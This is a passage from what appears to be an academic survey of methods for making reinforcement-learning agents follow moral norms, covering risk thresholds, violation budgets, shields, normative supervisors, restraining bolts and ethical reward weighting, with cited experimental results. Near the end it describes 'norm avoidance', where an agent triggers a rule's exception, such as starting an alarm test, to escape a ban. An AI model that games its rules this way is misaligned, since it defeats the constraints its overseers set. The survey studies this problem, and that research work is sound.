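Suppose the threshold is 10% and an agent considers two independent acts, each with an 8% chance of violating the prohibition and each with excellent consequences. Each act is permissible whether or not the agent performs the other. Performing both carries a risk of $1 - 0.92^2$, or about 15%, so the pair is forbidden. Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal justice. A court that convicts without certainty will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials, even if each verdict was acceptable at the time.

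Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends the threshold and tries to determine where it should be. In his example, a man has tickets to a game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. Tarsney asks whether painting stochastically dominates the game, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach 20, and more likely to reach 5 and to reach infinity, so he should paint. Below 50%, the game is more likely to reach 20, and neither option dominates.

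This gives a threshold without anybody having to pick it, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that kept promises are infinitely good. If keeping the promise were worth only the 5 points for painting, the game would have the better chance of reaching 20 unless the man were certain that he had promised. A threshold of one half is also lax, because in cases built like this one, dominance doesn't rule out an act with a 40% chance of violating the prohibition. Tarsney calls his answer to the problem of combined risks intuitively imperfect.

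Deontologists who don't believe in absolute prohibitions can give each violation a large but finite negative value and multiply it by the probability that the violation occurs. This avoids the paradox but brings back a blended reward, and Tarsney thinks it abandons most of what made deontology distinctive.

### A budget for violations

A constrained Markov decision process limits violations without putting them in the task reward. Let $R$ be the total task reward in an episode, $C$ the number of violations and $d$ the budget. The agent looks for the policy that solves

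$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

Suppose policy A earns 10 with one violation, policy B earns 4 with none, and the budget allows 0.5 violations on average. An agent that follows A with probability $p$, and B otherwise, earns $4 + 6p$ on average and commits $p$ violations. Its best option within the budget is $p = 0.5$, which earns 7. The constrained optimum is therefore a coin toss between A and B, like the one between cleaning and checking in the care home.

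If a penalty of $\lambda$ per violation replaces the budget, no fixed value of $\lambda$ enforces the mixture. Policy A scores $10 - \lambda$ and B scores 4, so the agent always chooses A if $\lambda$ is below 6 and always chooses B if it is above 6. At exactly 6, A, B and every mixture of the two score 4, so the agent has no reason to choose A only half the time. It could choose A every time and break the budget.

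A common training method gets round this by letting the penalty move. After each round of training it updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d),$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the average number of violations in recent episodes and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. In the example, the agent follows A until the penalty passes 6, switches to B, and switches back once the penalty has fallen. Its violations can average 0.5 over training, but a learner that always jumps to the best single policy is following either A or B at any given moment. If the designer stops training at a bad time, the finished agent violates the constraint in every episode.

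Still, a budget is more robust to changes in the task than a penalty weight is. If A's task value rises from 10 to 20, the break-even penalty rises from 6 to 16, and an agent with a fixed penalty of 7 goes from never violating the constraint to always violating it. With the budget of 0.5, the optimum remains half A and half B. The designer can also read the violations directly, because they are totaled separately from task value.

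It is morally strange to permit half a violation per episode. In this example the optimal agent uses the whole budget, because violations increase its reward. If the violation is a broken promise, the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to keep its promise. The resident it lets down still has a complaint, even though the robot stayed within its budget. A strict side-constraint would need a budget of zero, but an expected count of zero rules out any chance of a violation, which brings back the problem of forbidding any risk.

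A positive budget makes more sense as a tolerance for accidents. If an episode can contain at most one violation, the expected number of violations equals the probability of one, so a budget of 0.1 is a risk threshold of 10%. Applying the budget to the whole episode also avoids part of the paradox. Two acts with an 8% risk each add up to 0.16 expected violations, which exceeds the budget, so the agent may perform either act but not both, and whether one is permissible depends on whether the agent performs the other. The difficulty returns across episodes. A robot that runs an independent 10% risk every day has about a 96% chance of at least one violation in thirty days.

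The constraint also doesn't distinguish accidents from deliberate wrongs. If a careful robot's accidents use up only a fifth of the budget, the constraint allows it to commit deliberate violations up to the remaining four-fifths. A designer could prevent this by counting the two separately and allowing no deliberate violations, if the model of the environment contains enough information to tell them apart.

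### One broken promise now or two later

Suppose the care-home robot has promised to visit Ann at noon, and Ben and Carla in the afternoon. If it visits Ann, it will run out of charge and miss Ben and Carla. If it recharges at noon, it breaks its promise to Ann but keeps the other two. The promises are equally serious, and the two plans earn the same task reward.

Recharging leads to one violation and visiting Ann leads to two. With a budget of 1, the robot must recharge. With a budget of 1.5, it may visit Ann on at most half of such days, and with a budget below 1, no policy stays within the limit. Tightening the budget therefore pushes the robot towards breaking its promise to Ann, as a utilitarianism of rights would. The budget differs from that view only in letting the robot stop reducing violations once it is within the limit.

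A shield is a separate mechanism that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can carry them out. If the shield blocks any action that breaks a promise at that moment, the robot can't leave to recharge, so it visits Ann, as the side-constraint view requires. By the afternoon, though, the robot has no charge and can't keep its promise to either Ben or Carla. If doing nothing also counts as breaking a promise, the shield has to block everything. A more cautious shield could look ahead and permit only actions that leave the robot able to avoid every violation. But no such action exists at noon, so this shield wouldn't help the robot choose between Ann and the others.

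*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) criticises a similar device, the ethical governor, which decides as each action comes up whether it is required, permitted or prohibited. The paper calls the governor myopic because it considers only the immediate reaction. This is a fault in a robot that makes promises, since a little foresight would have led it to charge its battery in the morning or to promise less. But when the robot is deciding whether to break its word to Ann, Nozick's view requires it to ignore the later violations. A robot with side-constraints must therefore use foresight in only some of its decisions about promises.

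### Testing the whole policy

Svegliato and colleagues propose to judge complete policies. Their moral principle $\rho$ is a function that labels each policy moral or immoral, and the agent maximises its task value among the policies that pass:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi).$$

If no policy passes, they call the system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider it. If one does, the "price of morality" is the largest gap in value, over all states, between the best policy overall and the best moral one. To find the best moral policy, they work with the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. Task value and each of their moral tests are linear in these numbers, so standard linear programming solves the problem.

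They offer three principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory.

| Theory | A policy passes if |
|---|---|
| Divine command theory | it has no chance of entering a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | its expected total penalty for neglected duties is within a tolerance |
| Virtue ethics | every action matches what a moral exemplar did in the same state |

The tests give different answers for the care-home robot. If every broken promise is a forbidden state, no policy passes the divine command test. If the only forbidden states are those in which the robot has just broken a promise it could still have kept, visiting Ann passes and recharging fails. (The robot could then excuse itself by draining its own battery, so the definition needs more work.) The test for prima facie duties is again an expected budget, and it favours recharging. Under virtue ethics, the answer depends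 entirely on what the exemplar did. Testing whole policies can therefore accommodate Nozick's view or his opponents' equally well, but the developer has to choose between them when writing the test.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the principles on a simulated self-driving car with three navigation tasks. The car chooses its roads and whether to drive 10 miles per hour below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 above it. Pedestrian traffic is heavy 20% of the time. The reward reflects travel time. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best amoral policy.

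| Principle and setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: also below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties: tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties: tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics: cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
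| Virtue ethics: exemplars also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

As expected, the prices rise when more states are forbidden and fall when the tolerance is higher. The second and fifth rows are identical because the cautious exemplars drive at the limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest the divine command rules allow. In this test, the choice of rules affected the car's behaviour more than the choice of ethical theory did. With a tolerance of 9, the car used its allowance on the first road, where it drove at the limit in heavy traffic and sometimes sped in light traffic.

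In a small user study, seven experts in planning and robotics, none with a background in ethics, had to make the car obey two requirements: it must never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, and it may speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once in expectation. Each expert tried this once by changing the reward and once by defining duties and a tolerance. When they used duties, every expert produced an optimal policy with exactly one expected violation, in 24 minutes on average. Changing the reward took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies were either too aggressive or slower than necessary.

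The study had only seven participants, and its task suited the new method. A tolerance directly expresses "at most once in expectation", whereas changing the reward may not guarantee it under any setting, as policies A and B illustrate. The study gives some evidence that developers find budgets easier to specify directly than through weights. A rule that no expected budget can express would have been a harder test for both methods.

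### Ethical on average

An expected budget allows a bad episode if enough good ones offset it. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) measured how much this matters in practice using Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights. In their main test, the agent commits a violation whenever it kills a harmless creature such as a cow. It could farm plants for food instead, but killing is easier.

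They compared four ways of training the agent:

- a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, in some versions ending the episode after one violation or after four
- a weighted sum of game reward and ethical penalty, with five different weights
- a limit on average violations, enforced by a moving penalty
- a limit on violations within each episode

The last method scores each episode by its own totals. If an episode has game return $R$ and $v$ violations, and the agent may commit $k$, its utility is

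$$u(R,v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v.$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when its input is well above zero and close to 0 when it is well below. With $k = 1$, an episode with a return of 34 is worth about 32.9 after one killing and −1.9 after two. The penalty of 1 per violation is set below the roughly 2.5 points that a killing earns, so that the agent has a reason to use its allowance.

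During training, the agent receives the change in $u$ after every step and also observes its running totals. The change in $u$ is a single reward, made possible by this extra memory, like the care-home reward that depended on the number of checks so far. To test whether the memory alone made the difference, Singh and colleagues gave the same running totals to agents trained on a weighted sum. Those agents' worst episodes were about as bad as those of ordinary weighted-sum agents with similar returns.

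Singh and colleagues trained each version three times and tested all the agents in the same environment, where a detector counted every violation without penalizing it. The agent with no ethical training had a return of 37.05 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Every method's return was about 16% lower than this when violations were driven close to zero. The methods were indistinguishable on average return and average violations, so Singh and colleagues compared how much violations varied among agents with similar returns.

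| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average of at most 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent has a much heavier tail, but it also has the highest return, which Singh and colleagues say makes the comparison generous to it. In this game, however, extra return comes partly from extra killing, so a more permissive weight probably explains some of the heavier tail. The comparison between the two budgets is cleaner, at 0.4% against 1.3%. That gap is statistically significant but small, and the agents had different limits. The first was limited to one killing in any episode, and the second to an average of half a killing.

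In a second test, each unit of wood the agent took beyond eight counted as a violation, and the gap was larger. The agent with a limit per episode exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on the average. But one training run collapsed, and the agents had little incentive to use their budget in this test. A third test, on attacking distant enemies, was uninformative because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked them.

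These results come from one game, and the paper is still under review. They support reporting more than averages, since a count of bad episodes revealed differences that the average scores hid. They also confirm that an agent will commit violations that its limit allows. The agent with a limit of one killing per episode killed in about half of its episodes (the paper gives 48% in one place and 56% in another). Raising the limit from one to two and then four didn't improve its return, but the average number of killings in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10.

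A limit per episode prevents an agent from offsetting bad days with good ones, but it still applies to the total violations within a day. With a limit of one broken promise a day, the care-home robot would recharge and leave Ann waiting at noon, because recharging breaks one promise and visiting her breaks two.

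## Norms with conditions, exceptions and duties of repair

Many norms are harder to state than a ban on breaking promises. Drivers must stop at a red light, but in some places they may turn right if it is safe, so the rule has an exception and the exception has a condition. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses the example of a home-care robot that should give medication after breakfast every day except on fasting days. Norms can also conflict, and some apply only after somebody has broken another one. A fixed list of forbidden actions can't capture this, because whether an action is forbidden depends on the situation and on the other norms.

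The red light also shows why a machine needs definitions as well as commands. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) distinguishes norms that regulate behaviour from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe. People supply these definitions without thinking, but a car must be given them before it can apply a ban on proceeding to a right turn.

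### A duty to warn

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises only because another duty has been violated. Suppose the care-home robot must not block the fire exit, but must warn the residents at once if it does. Its trolley jams in the exit doorway. Freeing the trolley takes three steps. Warning the residents takes one, during which the trolley stays where it is.

The designer gives the robot a flat penalty of 1 for every step on which it violates any norm. If the robot frees the trolley in silence, it scores −3. If it warns the residents first, the exit stays blocked for four steps, so the robot scores −4. The flat penalty therefore favours silence. Even if the robot could warn the residents while it worked, it would score −3 with or without the warning, so it would have no reason to warn them.

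One solution is to add a second penalty of 1 for every step on which the exit is blocked and the robot hasn't yet warned anyone. It is a bad idea to keep the flat penalty and add a bonus of 5 for giving a warning instead.

| Behaviour | Flat penalty | Two separate penalties | Flat penalty with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the exit clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block it, warn, then clear it | −4 | −4 | +1 |
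| Block it, then clear it in silence | −3 | −6 | −3 |

With the bonus, the robot earns the most reward by blocking the exit so that it can warn people about it. The two penalties rank the three behaviours correctly, even when the designer adds them into a blended reward, so some fixed weights produce the right behaviour here. But the designer has to notice that two norms are involved, and the robot's state has to include whether it has already given the warning.

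### The normative supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori proposed leaving this kind of reasoning to a separate program. Their normative supervisor filters a trained agent's actions, as a shield does, but it uses a whole system of norms to work out which actions to block. It reasons in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission in which conclusions can be overridden.

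The logic has strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which hold unless a conflicting rule defeats them. It also has defeaters, which can block a defeasible rule's conclusion but can't establish one of their own. The ban on proceeding at a red light is a defeasible rule, and the permission to turn right when it is safe is a defeater. If two rules conflict, the designer can state which one wins.

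Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, sets out what the supervisor does in each state:

1. It translates the situation into facts, such as "the light is red", and combines them with the norms. It also adds rules stating that the agent can take only one action at a time, so if one action is obligatory, all the others are forbidden.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
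3. If an action is provably obligatory, the supervisor leaves the agent only that one. Otherwise it removes every action that is provably forbidden.
4. If no action is left, the supervisor counts the applicable rules that each action conflicts with and keeps the actions with the fewest conflicts. This is the "lesser evil" step.
5. The agent takes whichever remaining action it expects to earn the most reward.

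Suppose a car at a red light can wait, drive straight on or turn right. The ban on proceeding rules out driving straight on and turning right, but the permission overrides the ban for right turns while nothing is within a metre of the car. The car can therefore wait or turn right. If a cyclist pulls up alongside, the permission no longer applies and the car has to wait.

The supervisor intervenes only when the agent is about to act. In one of Neufeld's examples, a self-driving car arrives at a private road that it is not allowed to enter and has to turn back. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A different route would have avoided the problem, but the car planned its route without taking the norms into account. Svegliato and colleagues criticised the ethical governor for the same short-sightedness.

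### Turning verdicts into a second reward

Neufeld's 2022 method uses the supervisor during training as well. Whenever the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, the theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid it, and the agent receives an ethical reward:

$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the norms prove that } a \text{ is forbidden in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is any negative number. Changing it multiplies every policy's ethical value by the same factor, so it never changes which policies are ethically best. The agent learns its task values and ethical values separately. It then either adds them with fixed weights or gives the ethical values strict priority.

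Neufeld tested both versions on a game of Pac-Man with a 5-by-3 grid and one ghost that moves at random. As in Noothigattu and colleagues' experiment, the agent was not supposed to eat ghosts, but here the ban followed from more abstract norms. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The weighted sum and strict priority gave identical results, so the table shows them together.

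| Rewards used in training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Task and ethical | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task and ethical | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but badly damaged the agent's play, presumably because the agent had learned to rely on eating the ghost. Training with the ethical reward solved that problem, but the agent still ate a ghost about once every seven games. Nearly all of these violations disappeared when the supervisor was also active, so the agent could have avoided them. It had therefore not fully learned its ethical objective, even in a very small game.

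The method handled an exception well. When Neufeld added a norm that permitted eating the blue ghost, the agents trained on both rewards produced exactly the same results as the agent trained on the task alone. Neufeld did not have to reassess which actions deserved a penalty.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agents estimated values from a few features of the game instead of storing a value for every situation. The strict-priority agent stayed where it started because it could not violate any norms there. The weighted-sum agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 1,669 for the agent trained on the task alone.

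Neufeld then permitted the agent to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, and the weighted-sum agent still spared both. Its reward reflected the exception, but its features included only the number of ghosts nearby and not their colours, so it could not learn the distinction. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

### Conflicts and graded penalties

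Neufeld identifies two kinds of case that the 2022 method handles badly. One is a conflict between norms. When a parent speeds to get a dying child to hospital, the duty to the child overrides the speed limit. The method gives no penalty for speeding, which seems right in an emergency. But an agent can also cause a conflict. The care-home robot could have charged its battery in the morning, and now it can't keep all its promises. A small penalty for breaking the weaker norm would teach the robot to avoid such situations. The method gives none, because it doesn't distinguish conflicts the agent caused from conflicts it couldn't avoid.

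Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious problem. Suppose the robot is standing in front of a clear fire exit and can wait, push its trolley into the doorway while sounding a warning, or push it in without a warning. Waiting is obligatory and the robot can take only one action, so the other two are forbidden. The rules about taking one action at a time are strict, so they defeat the norm that calls for a warning. Both ways of blocking the exit therefore again receive the same flat penalty $p$.

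Neufeld suggested grading the penalty by how much of the normative system an action violates. The 2024 paper develops this idea as violation counting, where a violation is anything obligatory that the theorem prover cannot show to be the case. Waiting then counts as zero violations, blocking the exit with a warning as one, and blocking it silently as two.

The test case is a game about a travelling merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, so it should give up its goods there and then go around the second, although the route through the second is more profitable. The supervisor alone could already produce this behaviour. Neufeld uses the game to show that the 2022 training method fails on the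 duty to hand over the goods and that violation counting fixes this failure.

A count of violations depends on how the designer writes the norms. If the list includes both "keep the fire exit clear" and "keep all doorways clear", one trolley jammed in the fire exit counts as two violations. A plain count also gives blocking a fire exit the same weight as forgetting to greet a visitor. The "lesser evil" step has the same weaknesses because it also counts rules.

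The designer could set a different penalty for each norm, but then the sizes of the penalties matter. Suppose each step with the exit blocked carries a penalty of $b$, and each step without a warning adds a penalty of $u$. The total is $3b + 3u$ if the robot clears the exit in silence and $4b$ if it warns people first, so it warns them only if $3u > b$. If the designer considers a blocked exit more than three times as bad as a missing warning, the robot will clear the exit without warning anyone. That might be the right decision, but it doesn't follow from the logic of the norms. Neufeld's proof that the size of the penalty is irrelevant covers a single penalty for all violations, and doesn't extend to the ratio between two different penalties.

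### Rules with a memory

"Warn people at once" is a rule about the order of events, so the agent needs to remember what has happened. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and three co-authors proposed a way to enforce such rules called a restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Software converts the formula into an automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states depending on what happens at each step. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its surroundings and earns extra reward for satisfying the formula.

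Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, changed the formulas to describe violations and replaced the rewards with penalties. One reason is that an agent can satisfy a conditional norm because the norm's condition never arises. If the agent earned a reward for this, it could prolong an episode to collect more rewards.

Suppose that after the trolley jams, the robot must warn people before any resident reaches the exit. An automaton with two main states can keep track of this duty:

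| Current state | Event | Next state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning due | The trolley jams | Warning due | 0 |
| Warning due | The robot gives the warning | No warning due | 0 |
| Warning due | A resident reaches the exit | No warning due | 1 |

Without the automaton, the robot may see the same jammed trolley and approaching resident whether or not it has given the warning. The automaton's state distinguishes the two situations, so an ordinary Markov reward can express the rule. Giving the robot a running count of its daily checks works the same way. But the added memory makes learning harder, because ten such rules, each with a two-state automaton, could multiply the number of states by 1,024.

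In the 2024 version, designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. The following year, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan made each norm a separate objective in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. They tested the method on the travelling merchant, first with two norms that conflict and then with a duty of repair.

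| Test | Norm | Computed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Reach the market before sunset (top priority) | 15.5 |
| Conflict | Stay out of dangerous areas | 57.5 |
| Repair | Stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 |
| Repair | Hand over the goods if attacked there | 67.7 |

In the first test, the merchant went through one dangerous area because it had no other way to reach the market, but avoided the other. With only the norm against danger, it had circled near its home until time ran out. In the second test, it handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the other.

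These penalties have to outweigh what the agent gains by violating a norm, so they depend on the task as much as on morality. In the first test, the norm with top priority has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already has an incentive to reach the market, where it sells its goods. In the second test, the penalty for failing to hand over the goods has to be 23 times as large as the one for entering the banned area, probably because handing them over loses the agent so much reward. The blended reward therefore doesn't measure how serious each violation is, but the separate objectives still show how often the agent violated each norm.

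They also make it easier to change some norms. In a third test, the merchant was forbidden to take wood, but after 15 steps it gained permission to take some if it was carrying none. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again. Because the agent learns separate values for each norm, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent. However, the agent learned the remaining values under the old norms, so they may not lead to the best behaviour under the new ones.

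Computing the penalties for the first test took about two and a half hours, although the game is small, and Neufeld and colleagues describe the computation as very demanding. In 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler adapted normative restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, so that agents could learn norms in more complex environments.

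### Requirements about probability

Makarova and Abbas use a constraint instead of penalties. Their agent maximises its task reward subject to a probabilistic logical requirement, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". The algorithm starts from a policy that meets the requirement. It then goes through the states one at a time, discards any action whose chance of success is below the threshold, and switches to the best remaining action if that increases the task value. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

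They prove that the final policy meets the requirement and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it, but the proof appears to have a gap. The algorithm calculates an action's chance of success by assuming that the agent will return to its old policy afterwards. Suppose the old policy is certain to reach the goal, and the new action leaves the agent where it is. The algorithm gives this action a 100% chance of success, so it passes the test. But an agent that chooses it every time will never reach the goal.

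A policy that can't be improved one state at a time may also be far from the best. In a four-state example, the algorithm found the best policy that met the requirement. In a six-state example, where the agent needed at least a 30% chance of reaching a particular state, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Choosing some actions at random helped the algorithm get past such policies, but with the stricter requirement about avoiding a hazard, it still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

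The approach keeps the norm completely separate from the task, and nobody has to choose the size of a penalty. But a probability threshold has the problems Huemer raised about risks that add up. Makarova and Abbas also do not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

### Learning the norms, and getting around them

All these methods require someone to write down the norms and their priorities in advance. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) proposes an agent that learns them from corrections. In the test environment, a robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the river, and people who have fallen in and will drown without help.

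The robot learns default rules that link a fact to a duty. If it ignores somebody in the water, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule saying so. Similar feedback teaches it which duty comes first when it can't fulfil two at once. Separate parts of the program then carry out the duties. For instance, a shield stops the robot from pushing people off the bridge, and a neural network trained for rescues takes over when somebody is drowning.

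Dargasz reports that the prototype learned to infer its duties from feedback and to act on them. The judge was a program that followed fixed rules, so the experiments didn't test whether the robot could learn from people who disagree or make mistakes. They do support the narrower claim that an agent can learn a set of reasons case by case. This design also lets people inspect the learned rules directly, without having to work them out from a reward.

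The quality of those rules depends on the judge. Dargasz suggests that a robot could be justified in pushing one person off the bridge to rescue another, if it has learned that rescue takes priority. Nozick's side-constraints would forbid this. The rules also depend on facts, not probabilities, so a simple priority for rescue applies whether the robot has a 1% or a 99% chance of pushing somebody in. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the framework.

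*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that allows for stakeholders with different views about when a norm applies. Advisors represent stakeholders such as the agent's user, its manufacturer and the police, and they argue for and against applying a norm in the current situation. A reasoning program decides which arguments survive, and the agent learns from the verdicts by reinforcement learning. Writing all these arguments by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

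While building the system, Alcaraz identified a problem called norm avoidance, in which the agent manipulates the norms so that they no longer restrict it. Suppose the care-home robot may block the fire exit only during a test of the alarm. The robot could then start a test whenever blocking the exit would save time. The theorem prover would find no violation of the norm as written, so the ethical reward would stay at zero. Keeping the ethical objective separate from the task doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the ethical objective.

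Alcaraz tested several ways to prevent norm avoidance. The tests vary in whether the agent itself or something else brings about the exception. This matters because a robot that uses the doorway during somebody else's alarm test has done nothing wrong. The tests also vary in whether the agent could have reached its goal while obeying the original norm, and whether it has a second goal that happens to trigger the exception. In that last case, the same actions could be an innocent errand or a deliberate way around the rule.

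## Ethical embedding: a weight that makes norm-compliant behaviour optimal

Many of the methods so far require someone to choose the size of a moral penalty. Wu and Lin let the designer pick a scale factor, and the experts who adjusted rewards by hand in Svegliato and colleagues' study mostly got poor results. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proposed calculating the size instead. Their method, ethical embedding, combines a task reward and a separate ethical reward into a single reward for which every optimal policy is also ethically optimal. They knew of no earlier work using weighted sums that guaranteed ethical behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, added a procedure for writing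 the ethical reward.

### Writing the ethical reward

The 2022 paper defines a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms together with a function $E$ that scores actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). A forbidden action must have a negative score, and an obligatory one must score at least 0. The ethical reward is the sum of two parts:

$$R_N(s,a) = -\,(\text{number of norms that } a \text{ violates in } s), \qquad R_E(s,a) = \max(0,\,E(a)).$$

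The normative part, $R_N$, subtracts 1 for each violation. The evaluative part, $R_E$, adds a positive reward for praiseworthy acts. A blameworthy act that no norm forbids receives 0, because the designers didn't want to restrict the agent further. For the care-home robot, blocking the fire exit might receive −1, sitting with a lonely resident +0.5, and ignoring a greeting 0.

The evaluative part rewards acts that go beyond duty, such as charity, because an agent that only receives penalties has no reason to perform them. The normative part has the same weakness as Neufeld's violation counting, since two overlapping norms about one doorway double the penalty.

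Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the norms never contradict one another. They adopt the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that in a true dilemma there are good reasons for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This argument offers little reassurance if the machine caused the dilemma.

### Ethical and ethically optimal policies

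Let $V_0^{\pi}$, $V_N^{\pi}$ and $V_E^{\pi}$ be the expected totals of the task, normative and evaluative rewards under a policy $\pi$. In the 2021 paper, a policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on both moral parts:

$$V_N^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_N^{\pi'} \quad \text{and} \quad V_E^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_E^{\pi'}.$$

A policy is ethically optimal if it is ethical and no other ethical policy has a higher task value. The 2022 paper replaces the first condition with $V_N^{\pi} = 0$, so that an ethical policy never violates a norm.

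The two definitions give different results for the robot that must break its promise either to Ann or to both Ben and Carla. Ignoring discounting, recharging has a normative value of −1 and visiting Ann has −2. Recharging is therefore ethical under the 2021 definition, as it would be under a utilitarianism of rights. Under the 2022 definition, neither plan is ethical, so the method gives no solution.

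Both versions require the agent to be as praiseworthy as possible. This is odd, because the evaluative part was meant for acts that nobody is obliged to perform, yet an agent that obeys every norm but does slightly less good than it could counts as unethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may seem too restrictive, but argue that they need it to prove guarantees, much as game theorists assume that players always maximise their utility. A designer who only wants the norms obeyed can leave $R_E$ out.

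### Why a finite weight is enough

The agent trains on the blended reward $R_0 + w_e(R_N + R_E)$, where $w_e$ is the ethical weight. By the theorem, if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy exists, some finite $w_e$ makes every policy that is optimal for this reward ethically optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the 2021 paper, give the fullest proof. Write $V_{\text{eth}}$ for $V_N + V_E$, and mark the values of an ethically optimal policy with a star. An unethical policy $\rho$ may have a higher task value, but its ethical value is lower, so it loses once

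$$w_e > \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{*}}{V_{\text{eth}}^{*} - V_{\text{eth}}^{\rho}}.$$

This ratio is the task value that $\rho$ gains for each unit of ethical value it gives up. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any positive weight above it makes every unethical policy suboptimal. The ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so the optimal ones are those with the highest task value. Allowing random policies doesn't change the result, because a random policy can be optimal only if it mixes optimal deterministic policies.

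For policies A and B from the discussion of budgets, the ratio is the break-even penalty of 6. The ethically optimal policy is never unsupported, because it has the highest possible ethical value and so always ranks first when the weight is large enough.

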